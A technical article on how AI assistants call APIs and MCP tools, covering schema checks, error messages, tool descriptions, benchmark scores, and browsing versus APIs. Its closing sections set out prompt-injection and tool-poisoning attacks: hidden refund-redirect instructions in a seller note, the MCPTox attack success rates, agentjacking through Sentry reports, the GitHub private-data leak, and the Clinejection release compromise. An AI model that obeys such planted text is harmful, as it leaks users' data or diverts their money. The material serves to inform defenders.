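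A single accuracy score also combines malformed calls with valid calls that contain wrong values. *Gecko* (2026) had to sort GPT-4o's failed calls by hand to separate those that broke the schema from those that followed it but had an unsuitable value. A developer would want separate figures, since a schema check catches only malformed calls.

The answer keys can be wrong too. *SPRING-5* (2026), a study of methods for repairing tool documentation, found that its scoring had marked fifteen calls wrong because they obeyed the schema. The researchers changed the comparison so that, for example, a number and the same number written as text counted as equal, and the baseline score rose from 55.1% to 59.1%. Of the questions that neither model could answer, four had an answer key with a value outside the schema's list of allowed values, and seven needed an input that the schema didn't declare. A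 difference of a few points between two models may mean very little on a test with faults like these.

### What an error message should contain

When validation fails, the model needs to know what to change. In the Model Context Protocol, an invalid input is a tool execution error, which the server returns as an ordinary result with a flag:

```json
{"resultType": "complete",
 "content": [{"type": "text",
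   "text": "reason: got \"broken\". Use one of: damaged, not_received, other."}],
 "isError": true}
```

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested which parts of such a message are useful. Two small models played 50 text adventure games. They submitted a plan of up to four commands, and if the game rejected a command, they could try again, up to four attempts in all.

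| Message after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, games won | Llama 3.1 8B, games won |
|---|---|---|
| "Command 1 is not admissible" | 14 | 8 |
| Position of the error and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, with a list of valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, with a list of valid commands, in JSON | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the gain came from listing the valid alternatives, which worked as well in prose as in JSON. More attempts without that list didn't help. Sigdel and Baral's detailed messages had no effect, but a model with half a billion parameters may be too small to use them.

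When a server rejects a call, it can list the three permitted values for `reason`, but it should be more careful about listing order numbers. If it replies to a call for order 9999 with "Orders on this account: 1042, 1057", the model may pick one of them and make a valid call for the wrong order. A better reply would be an instruction to ask the customer which order they mean.

Where the error message appears in the conversation also matters. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a model must choose between repeating a call, correcting it and giving up. If the shop's server is briefly unavailable, the same call may work a moment later (though repeating a refund after a timeout can pay it twice). If the access token lacks `refunds:write`, changing the inputs won't help. When the researchers left a temporary error in the tool result, where host programs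 normally put it, five of six mid-sized open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

They then kept the failed call in the conversation and added a new user message containing the error and one sentence about what to do next. On one benchmark, this raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. On another, with 24 longer tasks, it made no measurable difference. Results improved further when the program could identify the exact type of fault, so the shop has good reason to return specific error codes. The method creates a security risk because it copies text from a server into the place meant for the user's own words.

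None of this helps with a call for 40p. It passes every check, so there is no error message.

### Rules that link one field to another

Some wrong or impossible calls become malformed ones if the schema is more precise. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol allows tool schemas to use any keyword from the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, including keywords that make one field depend on another. Suppose again that a refund paid as a voucher needs an email address:

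```json
"inputSchema": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "orderId": {"type": "integer"},
    "amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
    "method": {"enum": ["card", "voucher"]},
    "email": {"type": "string"},
    "receiptLanguage": {"enum": ["en", "cy"]}},
  "required": ["orderId", "amount", "method"],
  "if": {"properties": {"method": {"const": "voucher"}}},
  "then": {"required": ["email"]},
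  "dependentRequired": {"receiptLanguage": ["email"]}}
```

The `if` and `then` lines make `email` required when `method` is `voucher`. The last line makes `email` required whenever the call sets `receiptLanguage`, because the shop can't email a receipt without an address. This schema keeps a flat list of inputs, as FastMCP's converter does, but doesn't lose the rule about email.

The extra keywords help only if software supports them. A decoder that can't handle `if` won't enforce the rule while the model writes the call, so the server has to check it afterwards. Complicated combinations can also take a lot of computing power to check, so the revision sets limits.

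### How good tool descriptions are

The meaning of a field often appears only in a description. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and an average below 3 counted as a flaw.

| Flaw | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Doesn't state the tool's limits | 89.8% |
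| Doesn't explain when to use it | 89.3% |
| Doesn't explain the inputs | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Missing or poor examples | 77.9% |
| Unclear purpose | 56.0% |

The descriptions of 97.1% of the tools had at least one flaw. Servers from companies such as PayPal and GitHub did no better than those from volunteers. PayPal's invoice tool, for instance, had the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." The 97.1% figure is high largely because the criteria were strict. A description without a good example counted as flawed, yet when the researchers removed the examples from their own improved descriptions, success didn't fall significantly. The 56% with an unclear purpose is more worrying. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) observes that MCP descriptions have no established standard like those for ordinary software documentation, which is one likely cause.

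Hasan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the descriptions, drawing the examples and limits from records of real calls, and tested the new descriptions on 231 tasks in six subject areas. Across four models, the share of tasks completed rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. GPT-4.1 improved most, from 18.2% to 29.4%. Results improved in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and subject and got worse in 4. The median number of steps rose by 67%.

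The losses and the extra steps are less certain than they look, because for three of the four models the results with the original descriptions came from an earlier publication. The researchers replaced the web search tool before testing the new descriptions, and two of the four losses were in web search. Only Qwen3-Next ran with both sets of descriptions in the same study. With the new descriptions, it completed 21.2% of tasks, up from 15.6%, and needed 26% fewer steps on average.

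Longer descriptions weren't always better. GPT-4.1 completed 40% of financial tasks with the original descriptions, 57.5% with the full rewrite and 67.5% with only the purpose and the advice on use. The full rewrite seems to have done worse than the shorter version partly because its generated section on limits contained vague and contradictory statements. A company that lets a model write its descriptions needs a person to check them.

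### A contract and a prompt

Hasan and colleagues describe a tool description as both a specification and an instruction to the model. The blog tianpan.co goes further, arguing that developers should stop generating tool definitions directly from an OpenAPI file. The definition is part of the model's prompt, so details that don't matter to a programmer may affect its calls. The model treats a default of 100 results, which the API team chose years ago for an old client, as an example of a normal value. It pays less attention to an important input listed seventh than to the first one, and it tends to guess the first item in a list of permitted values, which would be `damaged` in the shop's file.

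The blog offers no measurements for these effects, but research supports the general point. Faghih, Wang and colleagues showed in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that edits to a description alone can drastically increase how often models choose a tool over its competitors. (Attackers can use this too.)

Software enforces only the contract. It can reject a wrong type if the schema says `"type": "integer"`, but a sentence such as "amount is in pence" only makes the right call more likely. In the SilentProbe tests, most calls that broke a rule found only in a description failed without any error. A definition written separately from the API can also stop matching it. Strong models may gain little from better wording when an API's original text is already adequate, as happened with Salesloft's API.

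The two positions are compatible in practice, since the blog wants to keep the specification and add an edited layer on top. A developer can generate the field names, types, permitted values and conditional rules from the specification, so that they change when the API does, and write the description by hand:

```diff
- "description": "Refund all or part of an order"
+ "description": "Refund money to the customer for one order.
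+   Call getOrder first to see how much is refundable.
+   amount is in pence, so £40 is 4000.
+   If the customer has not named an order, ask which one."
```

Sam Partee, head of engineering at the tool company Arcade.dev, advises developers to begin a description with a verb, explain when to use the tool and stay under 600 words. That limit is generous, since the descriptions of 50 tools at 600 words each would take up about 40,000 tokens. The new text for `createRefund` has fewer than 50 words and addresses the mistakes that a schema can't catch, the 40p refund and the guessed order number. A rewrite can also make results worse, so the developer should run the same customer requests with the old and new text, check that the calls are valid, and compare the amounts and order numbers in them.

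## How often assistants complete whole tasks through APIs

The £40 refund takes two calls, but other requests take many more. Returning items from three orders, changing the delivery address for the replacements and finding the total refund could take 20 calls. A mistake in any call can make the task fail, so an assistant that gets nearly every call right can still fail a large share of tasks.

### How errors accumulate

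Suppose each call succeeds with a probability of 0.98, errors are independent of each other, and nothing repairs them. The chance that every call succeeds falls quickly as the task gets longer:

```text
 2 calls:  0.98^2  = 0.96
 5 calls:  0.98^5  = 0.90
20 calls:  0.98^20 = 0.67
50 calls:  0.98^50 = 0.36
```

Assistants can do better than this because they can recover from failed calls. If the model corrects half of them, the effective success rate per call rises from 0.98 to 0.99, and 82% of 20-call tasks succeed. If it corrects four fifths, 92% succeed. But the model can only correct errors it can detect, and some mistakes, such as refunding 40p instead of the intended amount, produce no error message.

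Errors are also not independent. Say that a tenth of the shop's tasks involve refunds paid as vouchers, and that the tool's description of vouchers is misleading. Calls in those tasks succeed 80% of the time, and calls in all other tasks always succeed. The average is still 98% per call, but far more 20-call tasks succeed than before:

```text
0.9 × 1.00^20 + 0.1 × 0.80^20 = 0.90
```

The same accuracy per call can therefore result in 67% or 90% of tasks succeeding, and a developer has to test whole tasks to find out which. But in the 90% case, the assistant fails nearly every customer who wants a voucher, and trying again is unlikely to help them.

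### Measuring consistency with pass^k

An average success rate can't distinguish an assistant that fails at random from one that always fails the same requests. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure that can. They call it pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), and it is the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over all tasks. To estimate it for one task, a tester runs the task n times, counts the successes, c, and calculates:

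```text
C(c,k) / C(n,k)
```

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, so the formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 8 trials and k = 4, the result is:

```text
C(6,4) / C(8,4) = 15 / 70 = 0.21
```

An assistant that succeeds in 75% of a few trials has an estimated 21% chance of succeeding four times in a row. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 32%, but this method overestimates the chance on average because the random error in the 75% figure doesn't cancel out when raised to a power.

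Programmers often use a more generous measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In this example, pass@4 is 100% because any four of the eight trials include a success. The measure suits writing code, where a program can test four drafts and keep one that works. It doesn't suit tasks such as issuing refunds, where a failed attempt may already have paid out money.

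Two assistants with the same average can have very different values of pass^k:

| | Results over 8 trials | Average | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 6 successes on every task | 75% | 21% |
| Assistant B | 8 successes on three quarters of the tasks, none on the rest | 75% | 75% |

Both assistants fail a quarter of customers, so the average is the relevant number for a customer with one request. But Assistant B is much easier to manage because, while Assistant A could fail on anything, B's developer can find out which kinds of request it fails and send those to the shop's staff.

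### Customer service in tau-bench

Yao and colleagues created τ-bench (tau-bench) to test assistants in conversations with customers. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The shop has an invented database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the assistant gets 15 tools, 7 of which change the database. It also gets a written policy, for example that customers can only exchange an order after delivery. Another language model plays the customer. If the £40 refund were a task in this test, its file might look like this:

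```json
{"instruction": "You are Ana Reid. Part of order 1042 arrived damaged and you want £40 back. You also want to know how much of your payment you could still claim afterwards.",
 "actions": [{
   "name": "createRefund",
   "arguments": {"orderId": 1042, "amount": 4000,
                 "reason": "damaged"}}],
 "outputs": ["25"]}
```

The simulated customer follows the `instruction`, and the assistant never sees the file. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the state that the listed `actions` would produce. It also checks that the assistant's messages contain the `outputs`, in this case the £25 left from the £65 payment. The assistant can word its messages as it likes and look up whatever it needs, but it fails if it refunds 40p, or if it makes the correct refund but states the wrong remaining amount. The check misses some faults. For example, an assistant still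 passes if it pays the refund without asking for the confirmation the policy requires.

The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Tasks that required more changes to the database were harder, as we would expect if errors accumulate.

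The researchers examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In 55% of them, the assistant used a wrong value in a call or gave the customer wrong information. In another 25%, it made a wrong decision. In one case, the policy allowed only one exchange per order and required the assistant to collect all the items first, but GPT-4o exchanged one item before collecting the other and could then no longer exchange the second. In the remaining 19%, the assistant dealt with only part of the request.

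Removing the written policy lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.4 points in the shop and by 22.4 points at the airline, where baggage allowances depend on membership level and cabin class. GPT-4o could handle most of the shop's tasks by common sense. A company with unusual rules can't rely on the model's common sense, and the tests suggest it should enforce as many rules as possible in its own code. Some of τ-bench's tools do enforce rules, such as by rejecting a payment method that isn't on the customer's account, but the airline's booking tool relies on the model to work out how many bags the customer must pay for.

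The airline tasks remained difficult for the models of 2025. The highest success rate on Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard is 56%, from o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Price was a poor predictor of success. The o4-mini run cost $11.36, or about 23 cents a task, while a Claude Opus 4.1 run cost $180.49 and reached 54%. These models are at least a year older than the current ones, so their scores are also out of date.

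Later versions of the test are more varied. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench added 114 telephone support tasks in which the customer can also call tools. For example, an assistant might have to get the customer to change a setting on their phone and then check the result. τ-trait gives the simulated customers different personalities and adds remote healthcare. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training assistants, still used τ-bench, τ-trait and pass^k in August 2026.

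### Tests on real MCP servers

MCP-Atlas, a test run by the data company Scale AI, has more recent scores. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) describes 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools from 36 real MCP servers, including those for GitHub, Notion, Slack and Google Maps. The requests don't name a server or tool. For each task, the model gets 10 to 25 tools, including 5 to 10 that are plausible but unnecessary, and typically needs 3 to 6 calls. In about a third of the tasks, a later step depends on what an earlier call returned.

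In one task, a user wanted the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, along with the start date and location of their company's most engaging campaign. GLM 4.5 found the abstract but looked for the campaigns in the wrong place and told the user it couldn't find any. GPT-5 found them in the company's Notion database and noticed that three had tied for most engaging.

Another model grades each answer by comparing it with a list of facts and giving 1, 0.5 or 0 points for each fact. GLM 4.5 got two of the five facts right and scored 0.4. The pass mark is an average of 0.75, so an answer can get one fact in four completely wrong and still pass. That may be acceptable for a research summary, but not for a refund if the amount is wrong.

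These are some of the scores that Scale AI listed in October 2026:

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.1% |

The margin of error is about 2 points for the top models, so the first two are effectively tied. Both fail roughly one task in eight. The list doesn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2.

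GPT-5 passed 44.5% of the tasks when Scale AI launched the test in 2025. Comparing that figure with 88.1% exaggerates the progress because the company changed the rules in April 2026. It improved the grading model, added retries after temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 calls. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 54.1% to 70.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 62.3% to 69.8%, probably because of these changes. Under the new rules, Fable 5.1, the best Claude model on the list, still scored 17 points higher than Opus 4.5 and failed less than half as many tasks.

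A success rate of 87% on tasks of 3 to 6 calls doesn't apply to longer tasks. A model with that rate would complete only 40% to 63% of tasks with 20 calls if every failure came from an independent error in a single call. This estimate is crude because many failures in MCP-Atlas have other causes.

It is unclear how many failures come from the tool calls themselves. The paper classifies 63.3% of the failures it diagnosed as cognitive, meaning that the calls were not the problem. Several strong models called the right tools successfully and then stopped too early or combined the results incorrectly. Scale AI's website, by contrast, attributes about half to two thirds of each model's failures to tool use. The most common failure it lists is making no tool call at all (36%), ahead of finishing only part of the task (26%) and giving a tool the wrong inputs (14%).

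The website's figures seem to date from a time when the best model passed 62% of tasks and the weakest passed fewer than 10%. A model that never calls a tool will fail almost every task, so weak models may account for much of that 36%. For current models, incomplete work is probably the bigger concern. For example, an assistant might refund one of two damaged items and report that everything is settled.

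MCP-Atlas also grades the final answer rather than the state of the services, so it mainly tests finding and combining information. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) scores the effects of an agent's actions on live MCP servers, which is closer to what a shop would want to know about refunds, but live services make results harder to reproduce. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticised existing tests for relying on outside services, and their *MCPAgentBench* instead uses simulated tools modelled on real definitions. Several other collections exist, including MCP-Universe, which *From Language to Action* (2026) describes as a set of realistic tasks for agents that use MCP.

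### Whether an API works better than a website

An assistant can also request the refund on the shop's website, where it reads the page or looks at a screenshot, then clicks and types. *Beyond Browsing* (Song et al., 2024) made an early comparison of the two approaches on a set of test websites called WebArena. Agents that could both browse and call APIs outperformed agents that could only browse by more than 24%, according to *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026). Because the better agents could still browse, this result shows the value of adding an API to a browser, not of replacing the browser, although the 2026 paper treats it as proof that direct access is superior to browsing.

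Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, compared the two methods separately. They built four simulated shops and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a graphics card or buying a product. One agent browsed the shops' pages and another called the shops' MCP servers. These are the averages across four models:

| | Browsing | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 57% | 62% |
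| Tokens per task | 241,136 | 139,569 |
| Cost per task | $0.52 | $0.27 |
| Time per task | 291 seconds | 62 seconds |

MCP was almost five times as fast and cost about half as much, but it completed only slightly more tasks. Even that small lead may not come from the interface, because the MCP servers could search by meaning while the browsing agent had to use the shops' ordinary text search. The quality of the operations behind an interface can matter more than the type of interface. A third agent, which searched a ready-made index of all four shops and called functions only to fill the basket and pay, did better than both, completing 68% of the tasks at $0.10 each.

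For tasks that involved filling a basket or paying, the better method depended on the model:

| Model | Completed by browsing | Completed through MCP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | 53% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 93% |

There were only 15 such tasks, so each accounts for nearly 7 percentage points, and Claude's lead with MCP amounts to one task. Browsing also did slightly better on vague requests, such as one for compact keyboards to use with a laptop when working remotely.

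Models have since become much better at using screens. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed about 78% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop work, according to *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026). That was above the reported human score. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) gave the same model the same operations either as buttons on a screen or as an API. The results differed by at most four points on each of four tests, and the model scored higher with the screen on two of them. The tests involved navigating buildings and marking objects in images and videos on screens designed for the agent, so a real shop's website could well be harder. But the paper also cites a 2026 test by the company NeoCognition in which the strongest agents did at least as well with screens as with APIs.

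Real websites seem to be harder. In September, 机器之心's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车* (2026) reported that leading models did badly on ClawBench, a test of everyday tasks on real websites, with a headline score of 33%.

Working through a screen is also still slow. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are long office tasks, so a refund would take far less time. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) explains that the agent needs many steps, may have to read a long description of each page, much of it redundant, and has to recover when a click fails or the layout changes. With the shop's API, the agent needs only two short requests.

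### When browsing still wins

An assistant can't complete a task through an API that lacks an operation the task needs. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. One group of agents could use only the screen, and the other could use only a fixed set of text commands prepared for each program. These commands aren't web APIs, but they also limit an agent to the operations a developer has provided.

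| Best agent | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Screen (GPT-5.4) | 59.1% | 456 seconds |
| Original commands (GPT-5.5) | 48.2% | 188 seconds |

The agent using the screen did better even though the agent using commands had the newer model. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the graders checked. When the researchers added what was missing, the agents using commands completed 69.3% of the tasks. The researchers knew the grading conditions when they made these additions, so 69.3% is an upper limit rather than what a developer should expect. They attributed 93.8% of 80 failures with the original commands to operations that were missing or didn't work as documented. In 61.3% of the failures by screen, the agent got the sequence of steps wrong, and in the rest it couldn't find the right menu or button.

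Official MCP servers often leave out operations that the company's API has. The median server in Mastouri and colleagues' comparison exposed only 19% of its company's API. Sometimes the API itself lacks an operation, as the shop's does for uploading a photo. If the shop wants to see the damage before it pays, an assistant that has only the API can't continue, while one with a browser can use the upload button on the website. *Surfer 2* (2025) points out that many programs have no API or MCP server, so the screen is the only way to operate them.

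A website can also supply information that a model has to specify in an API call. In a few of the failures that Zhou and colleagues examined, an agent using commands chose the wrong name or identifier when the program would have filled in the correct one on screen. The shop's refund form might have the customer's original card already selected, whereas an API with a `method` field would leave that choice to the model.

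Combining API calls with screen use seems to work best. *Learn from Move* (2026) notes that giving screen agents programmatic tools helped in two earlier projects, CoAct-1 and OSWorld-MCP, and Steiner and colleagues suggest browsing as a fallback where there is no API. In the shop example, the assistant would use `createRefund` for the payment and the website for the photo. The API's clearest advantages are speed and cost. Its advantage in accuracy is small with current models and disappears when operations are missing.

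### Real conditions missing from the tests

None of the scores in τ-bench or MCP-Atlas come from a real customer's account. τ-bench uses an invented database. MCP-Atlas runs real MCP servers, including ones for web search, but it fills their databases, documents and files with fixed test data and asks only questions whose answers stay the same over time. In a real account, the warehouse might mark order 1042 as returned between the assistant's two calls. Access tokens can also expire halfway through a task. Postman's *APIFlow-Bench* lists this among the failures of real API agents, along with retrying too aggressively and assuming that an action has taken effect without checking. Postman sells tools for developing APIs, so it has an interest in this list, but each failure is plausible for a refund.

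The customers are simulated too. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports criticism that simulated users may not capture how unpredictable people are, and that τ-bench covers too few kinds of business. Yao and colleagues saw a simulated customer approve a lamp without checking whether it had the desired features. Real customers also do this, but perhaps at a different rate.

Fixed data also hides the effects of changes to a service. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) tests such effects in desktop software by repeating the same tasks on different releases of six programs. An equivalent test for the shop would run the refund task before and after `reason` becomes required, once with an up-to-date tool definition and once with an outdated one.

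MCP-Atlas includes unnecessary tools to distract the model, not to deceive it. Researchers usually study attacks in separate tests, such as MCP-Tox, which covers malicious tool descriptions. A high score on ordinary tasks is therefore no evidence that an assistant would ignore an instruction a stranger had hidden in an order note.

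## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions and results

Suppose the example shop is a marketplace, and `getOrder` also returns a note from the seller:

```json
{"orderId": 1042, "paid": 6500, "refundable": 6500,
 "sellerNote": "(up to 500 characters, written by the seller)"}
```

The specification can require `sellerNote` to be text of at most 500 characters. A dishonest seller can meet that requirement with a note containing an instruction to pay refunds as vouchers to the seller's own email address. If the model follows the instruction, its `createRefund` call also fits the schema, because the method is permitted and the address is well formed. The shop's server accepts the call because the token is valid, the customer is correct and the amount is within the limit, and the seller receives a £40 voucher.

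Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. Well-written database code separates commands from the values they work on, so a customer's name can't turn into a command. But a language model has only markers that show where the user's message ends and a tool result begins. Training teaches it to give the user's text more weight, but no software enforces this priority. In its security advice for developers of browser agents, Chrome (2026) concludes that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself.

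A stricter schema helps in a few places. If the shop replaced the note with a list of three delivery states, the seller would have nowhere to write an instruction. But a similar restriction would undermine reviews, emails and bug reports, which are useful because people can write anything in them.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

A model receives a tool's description before it calls any tool. Willison gives a simplified example of what security researchers call tool poisoning. In his example, a tool that adds two numbers also has a text input, and its description contains an instruction to copy one of the user's settings files into that input without telling the user. Host programs don't normally show descriptions to users, so the tool looks like an ordinary calculator. The tool's operator can also add the instruction after the user has approved the tool.

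A poisoned tool can do harm without being called, because definitions from every connected server are in the same context and text from one server can affect calls to another. If a customer has connected a shop's server and a parcel tracker, the tracker's description could include a false rule that all refunds now go to a certain email address. The model would then call the shop's genuine tool with the wrong address, without calling the tracker.

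In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow instructions hidden in tool descriptions. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, added a tool with a poisoned description to the list and gave the model a harmless request. An attack succeeded if the model used a genuine tool to carry out the harmful action. The test had 1,348 cases and covered 20 combinations of model and settings.

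| Effect of the poisoned description | Refund example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls a different tool from the one the user needs | The customer asks where a parcel is, and the model requests a refund | 36.7% |
| The model makes an extra call first | The model reads a private file before it requests the refund | 26.7% |
| The model changes a value in the call the user wanted | The refund goes to the attacker's address | 46.7% |

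On average, models followed 36.5% of the attacks, and the most vulnerable, o1-mini, followed 72.8%. Models almost never recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. The researchers recorded only the calls that models wrote, so a confirmation prompt or a check on the server could have stopped some of them.

More capable models were often worse at resisting the attacks. Qwen3-8B followed 41.8% of them with reasoning switched on, compared with 14.0% with it off. A weak model may resist only because it can't carry out a complicated instruction.

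All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and good results against other kinds of injection may not carry over to tool descriptions. When Wang and colleagues put attacks designed for tool results into descriptions, the success rate fell to 0.1% or less. An instruction in a description needs a condition for when it applies, because the model reads it before there is anything to do. Developers therefore have to test descriptions and results separately.

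### Hostile text in the data a call returns

Outsiders can usually write to a service's data more easily than to its tool descriptions. Sentry, which collects error reports from apps, gives each app a public key for submitting them. The key is in the code of the app's web pages, so anyone can submit a false report. *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how the security company Tenet submitted false reports that imitated Sentry's own repair advice. Coding agents that fetched these reports through Sentry's MCP server ran the attacker's code. Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and the attack worked even when the agents had instructions to ignore untrusted data. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in a high figure.

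Hidden instructions can also come from the service itself. Around the start of December 2026, a developer's agent was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool when ordinary calls began to return errors containing instructions for the agent. The instructions were to report the computer's login name and public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own instructions and tools, none of which the calls needed. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such prompts to counter suspected automated abuse and promised to stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The developer sent nothing back, and there is no evidence that any agent complied.

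The responses came with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. A certificate identifies the sender, but it doesn't make an instruction safe to follow. The model also reads error messages, so a filter that checks only successful results would have missed these responses.

### The GitHub demonstration of 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on assistants that use GitHub's official MCP server. The attacker controlled only the text of one issue in a public repository, where anyone with an account can open an issue, such as a bug report. The assistant could read both that repository and the user's private ones, and could propose changes.

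Invariant Labs, a security company, placed an instruction in an issue in a demonstration repository and asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues. Claude read the issue, fetched information from the user's private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed change), which anyone could see. The information included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

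The damage was limited because the repositories existed only for the demonstration. With a real account, the main protection would have been Claude Desktop's default of asking the user before each call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

GitHub's server did what it was supposed to do throughout, so GitHub could not fix the problem by correcting its code. Invariant Labs, which sells software for the purpose, proposed a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session:

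```python
if session.repository is None:
    session.repository = call.repository
elif call.repository != session.repository:
    block(call)
```

Under this rule, Claude could still read the hostile issue, but the host program would block the next call, to a private repository. The program would also block legitimate tasks that involve two repositories. GitHub (2025) announced a narrower check in August. Its hosted MCP server now blocks calls that would expose a password, key or similar secret in a public repository, unless the user chooses to proceed. This stops a common kind of theft, but it would probably miss other private information, such as a salary or a plan to move abroad.

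### The Cline incident of 2026

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. In December 2025 its developers set up an agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, to sort GitHub issues. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, describes how one issue could lead to a false release of Cline. The developers' automation copied the issue's title, which the attacker controlled, straight into the part of the agent's prompt meant for the developers' own instructions.

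The agent had permission to run commands. Its login to GitHub was restricted, and the tokens for publishing new versions of Cline belonged to a separate job, but the two jobs shared a cache, a store of files kept for reuse. The attack used that connection:

1. The title gets the agent to install a package, which runs the attacker's code.
2. The code replaces files in the shared cache.
3. The nightly publishing job loads those files, and they send its tokens to the attacker.

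In a copy of the repository, Claude installed the package on every attempt. The researcher reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no substantive reply and published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent and replaced its tokens, but it deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program.

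Cline confirmed the release and the mistake with the token in emails to the researcher, and OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) reproduces its security advisory. The altered version also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Developers downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline says the versions for code editors, which most of its users have, were never affected. The same token would have let the intruder publish a version that stole passwords, which could have done far more damage.

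The agent's weakness and the unauthorised release are both well documented, and the first probably led to the second. LWN's item states as fact that the intruder got the token through an issue title. That is the most obvious route, but adnanthekhan found only signs that someone had tampered with the cache and could not tell how they had got in.

### Comments that reach an assistant through WebMCP

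A shop that uses WebMCP might offer a `getReviews` tool on its web page. Customers write the reviews, which creates the danger Manic warned about. The attacker controls only one review, but the assistant may be working in another customer's logged-in session. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* adds that an agent may also have that customer's browsing history and payment details, and see other websites.

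Chrome (2026) advises sites to label their tools. `untrustedContentHint` marks a tool that returns text from users or outside sources, and `consequentialHint` marks one with serious or irreversible effects, so that the browser can ask for confirmation. For agents, Chrome recommends rejecting very long results and limiting the agent to the sites the task needs.

The limit on sites makes it harder to send data elsewhere, but it doesn't prevent misuse of the shop's own refund tool. A dishonest site can omit the labels, and an agent can ignore them. They are also coarse. If the shop marks `getOrder` as untrusted because of the seller's note, the label also covers the refundable balance, even though the balance comes from the shop's own database. For now, WebMCP's small number of users probably limits the damage more than any of these measures.

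### How often attacks work on newer models

AgentDojo, released in 2024, was an early standard test of prompt injection through tool results. Wang and colleagues describe it as a simulated environment in which an agent carries out multi-step tasks and its actions have lasting effects. Its ready-made attacks made defences easy to compare, but also let developers report good results against attacks that were already well known.

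Contests are useful because people keep inventing new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that Gray Swan, an AI security company, organised with AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. Across 41 scenarios, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They wrote text for one fixed place, such as a review in a tool result, and had to get the model to take a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, the model's final message also had to give the user no sign of the action.

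Some attacks succeeded against every model tested, most of them from 2025. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which call they had to cause, so the test was easier than most real attacks would be.

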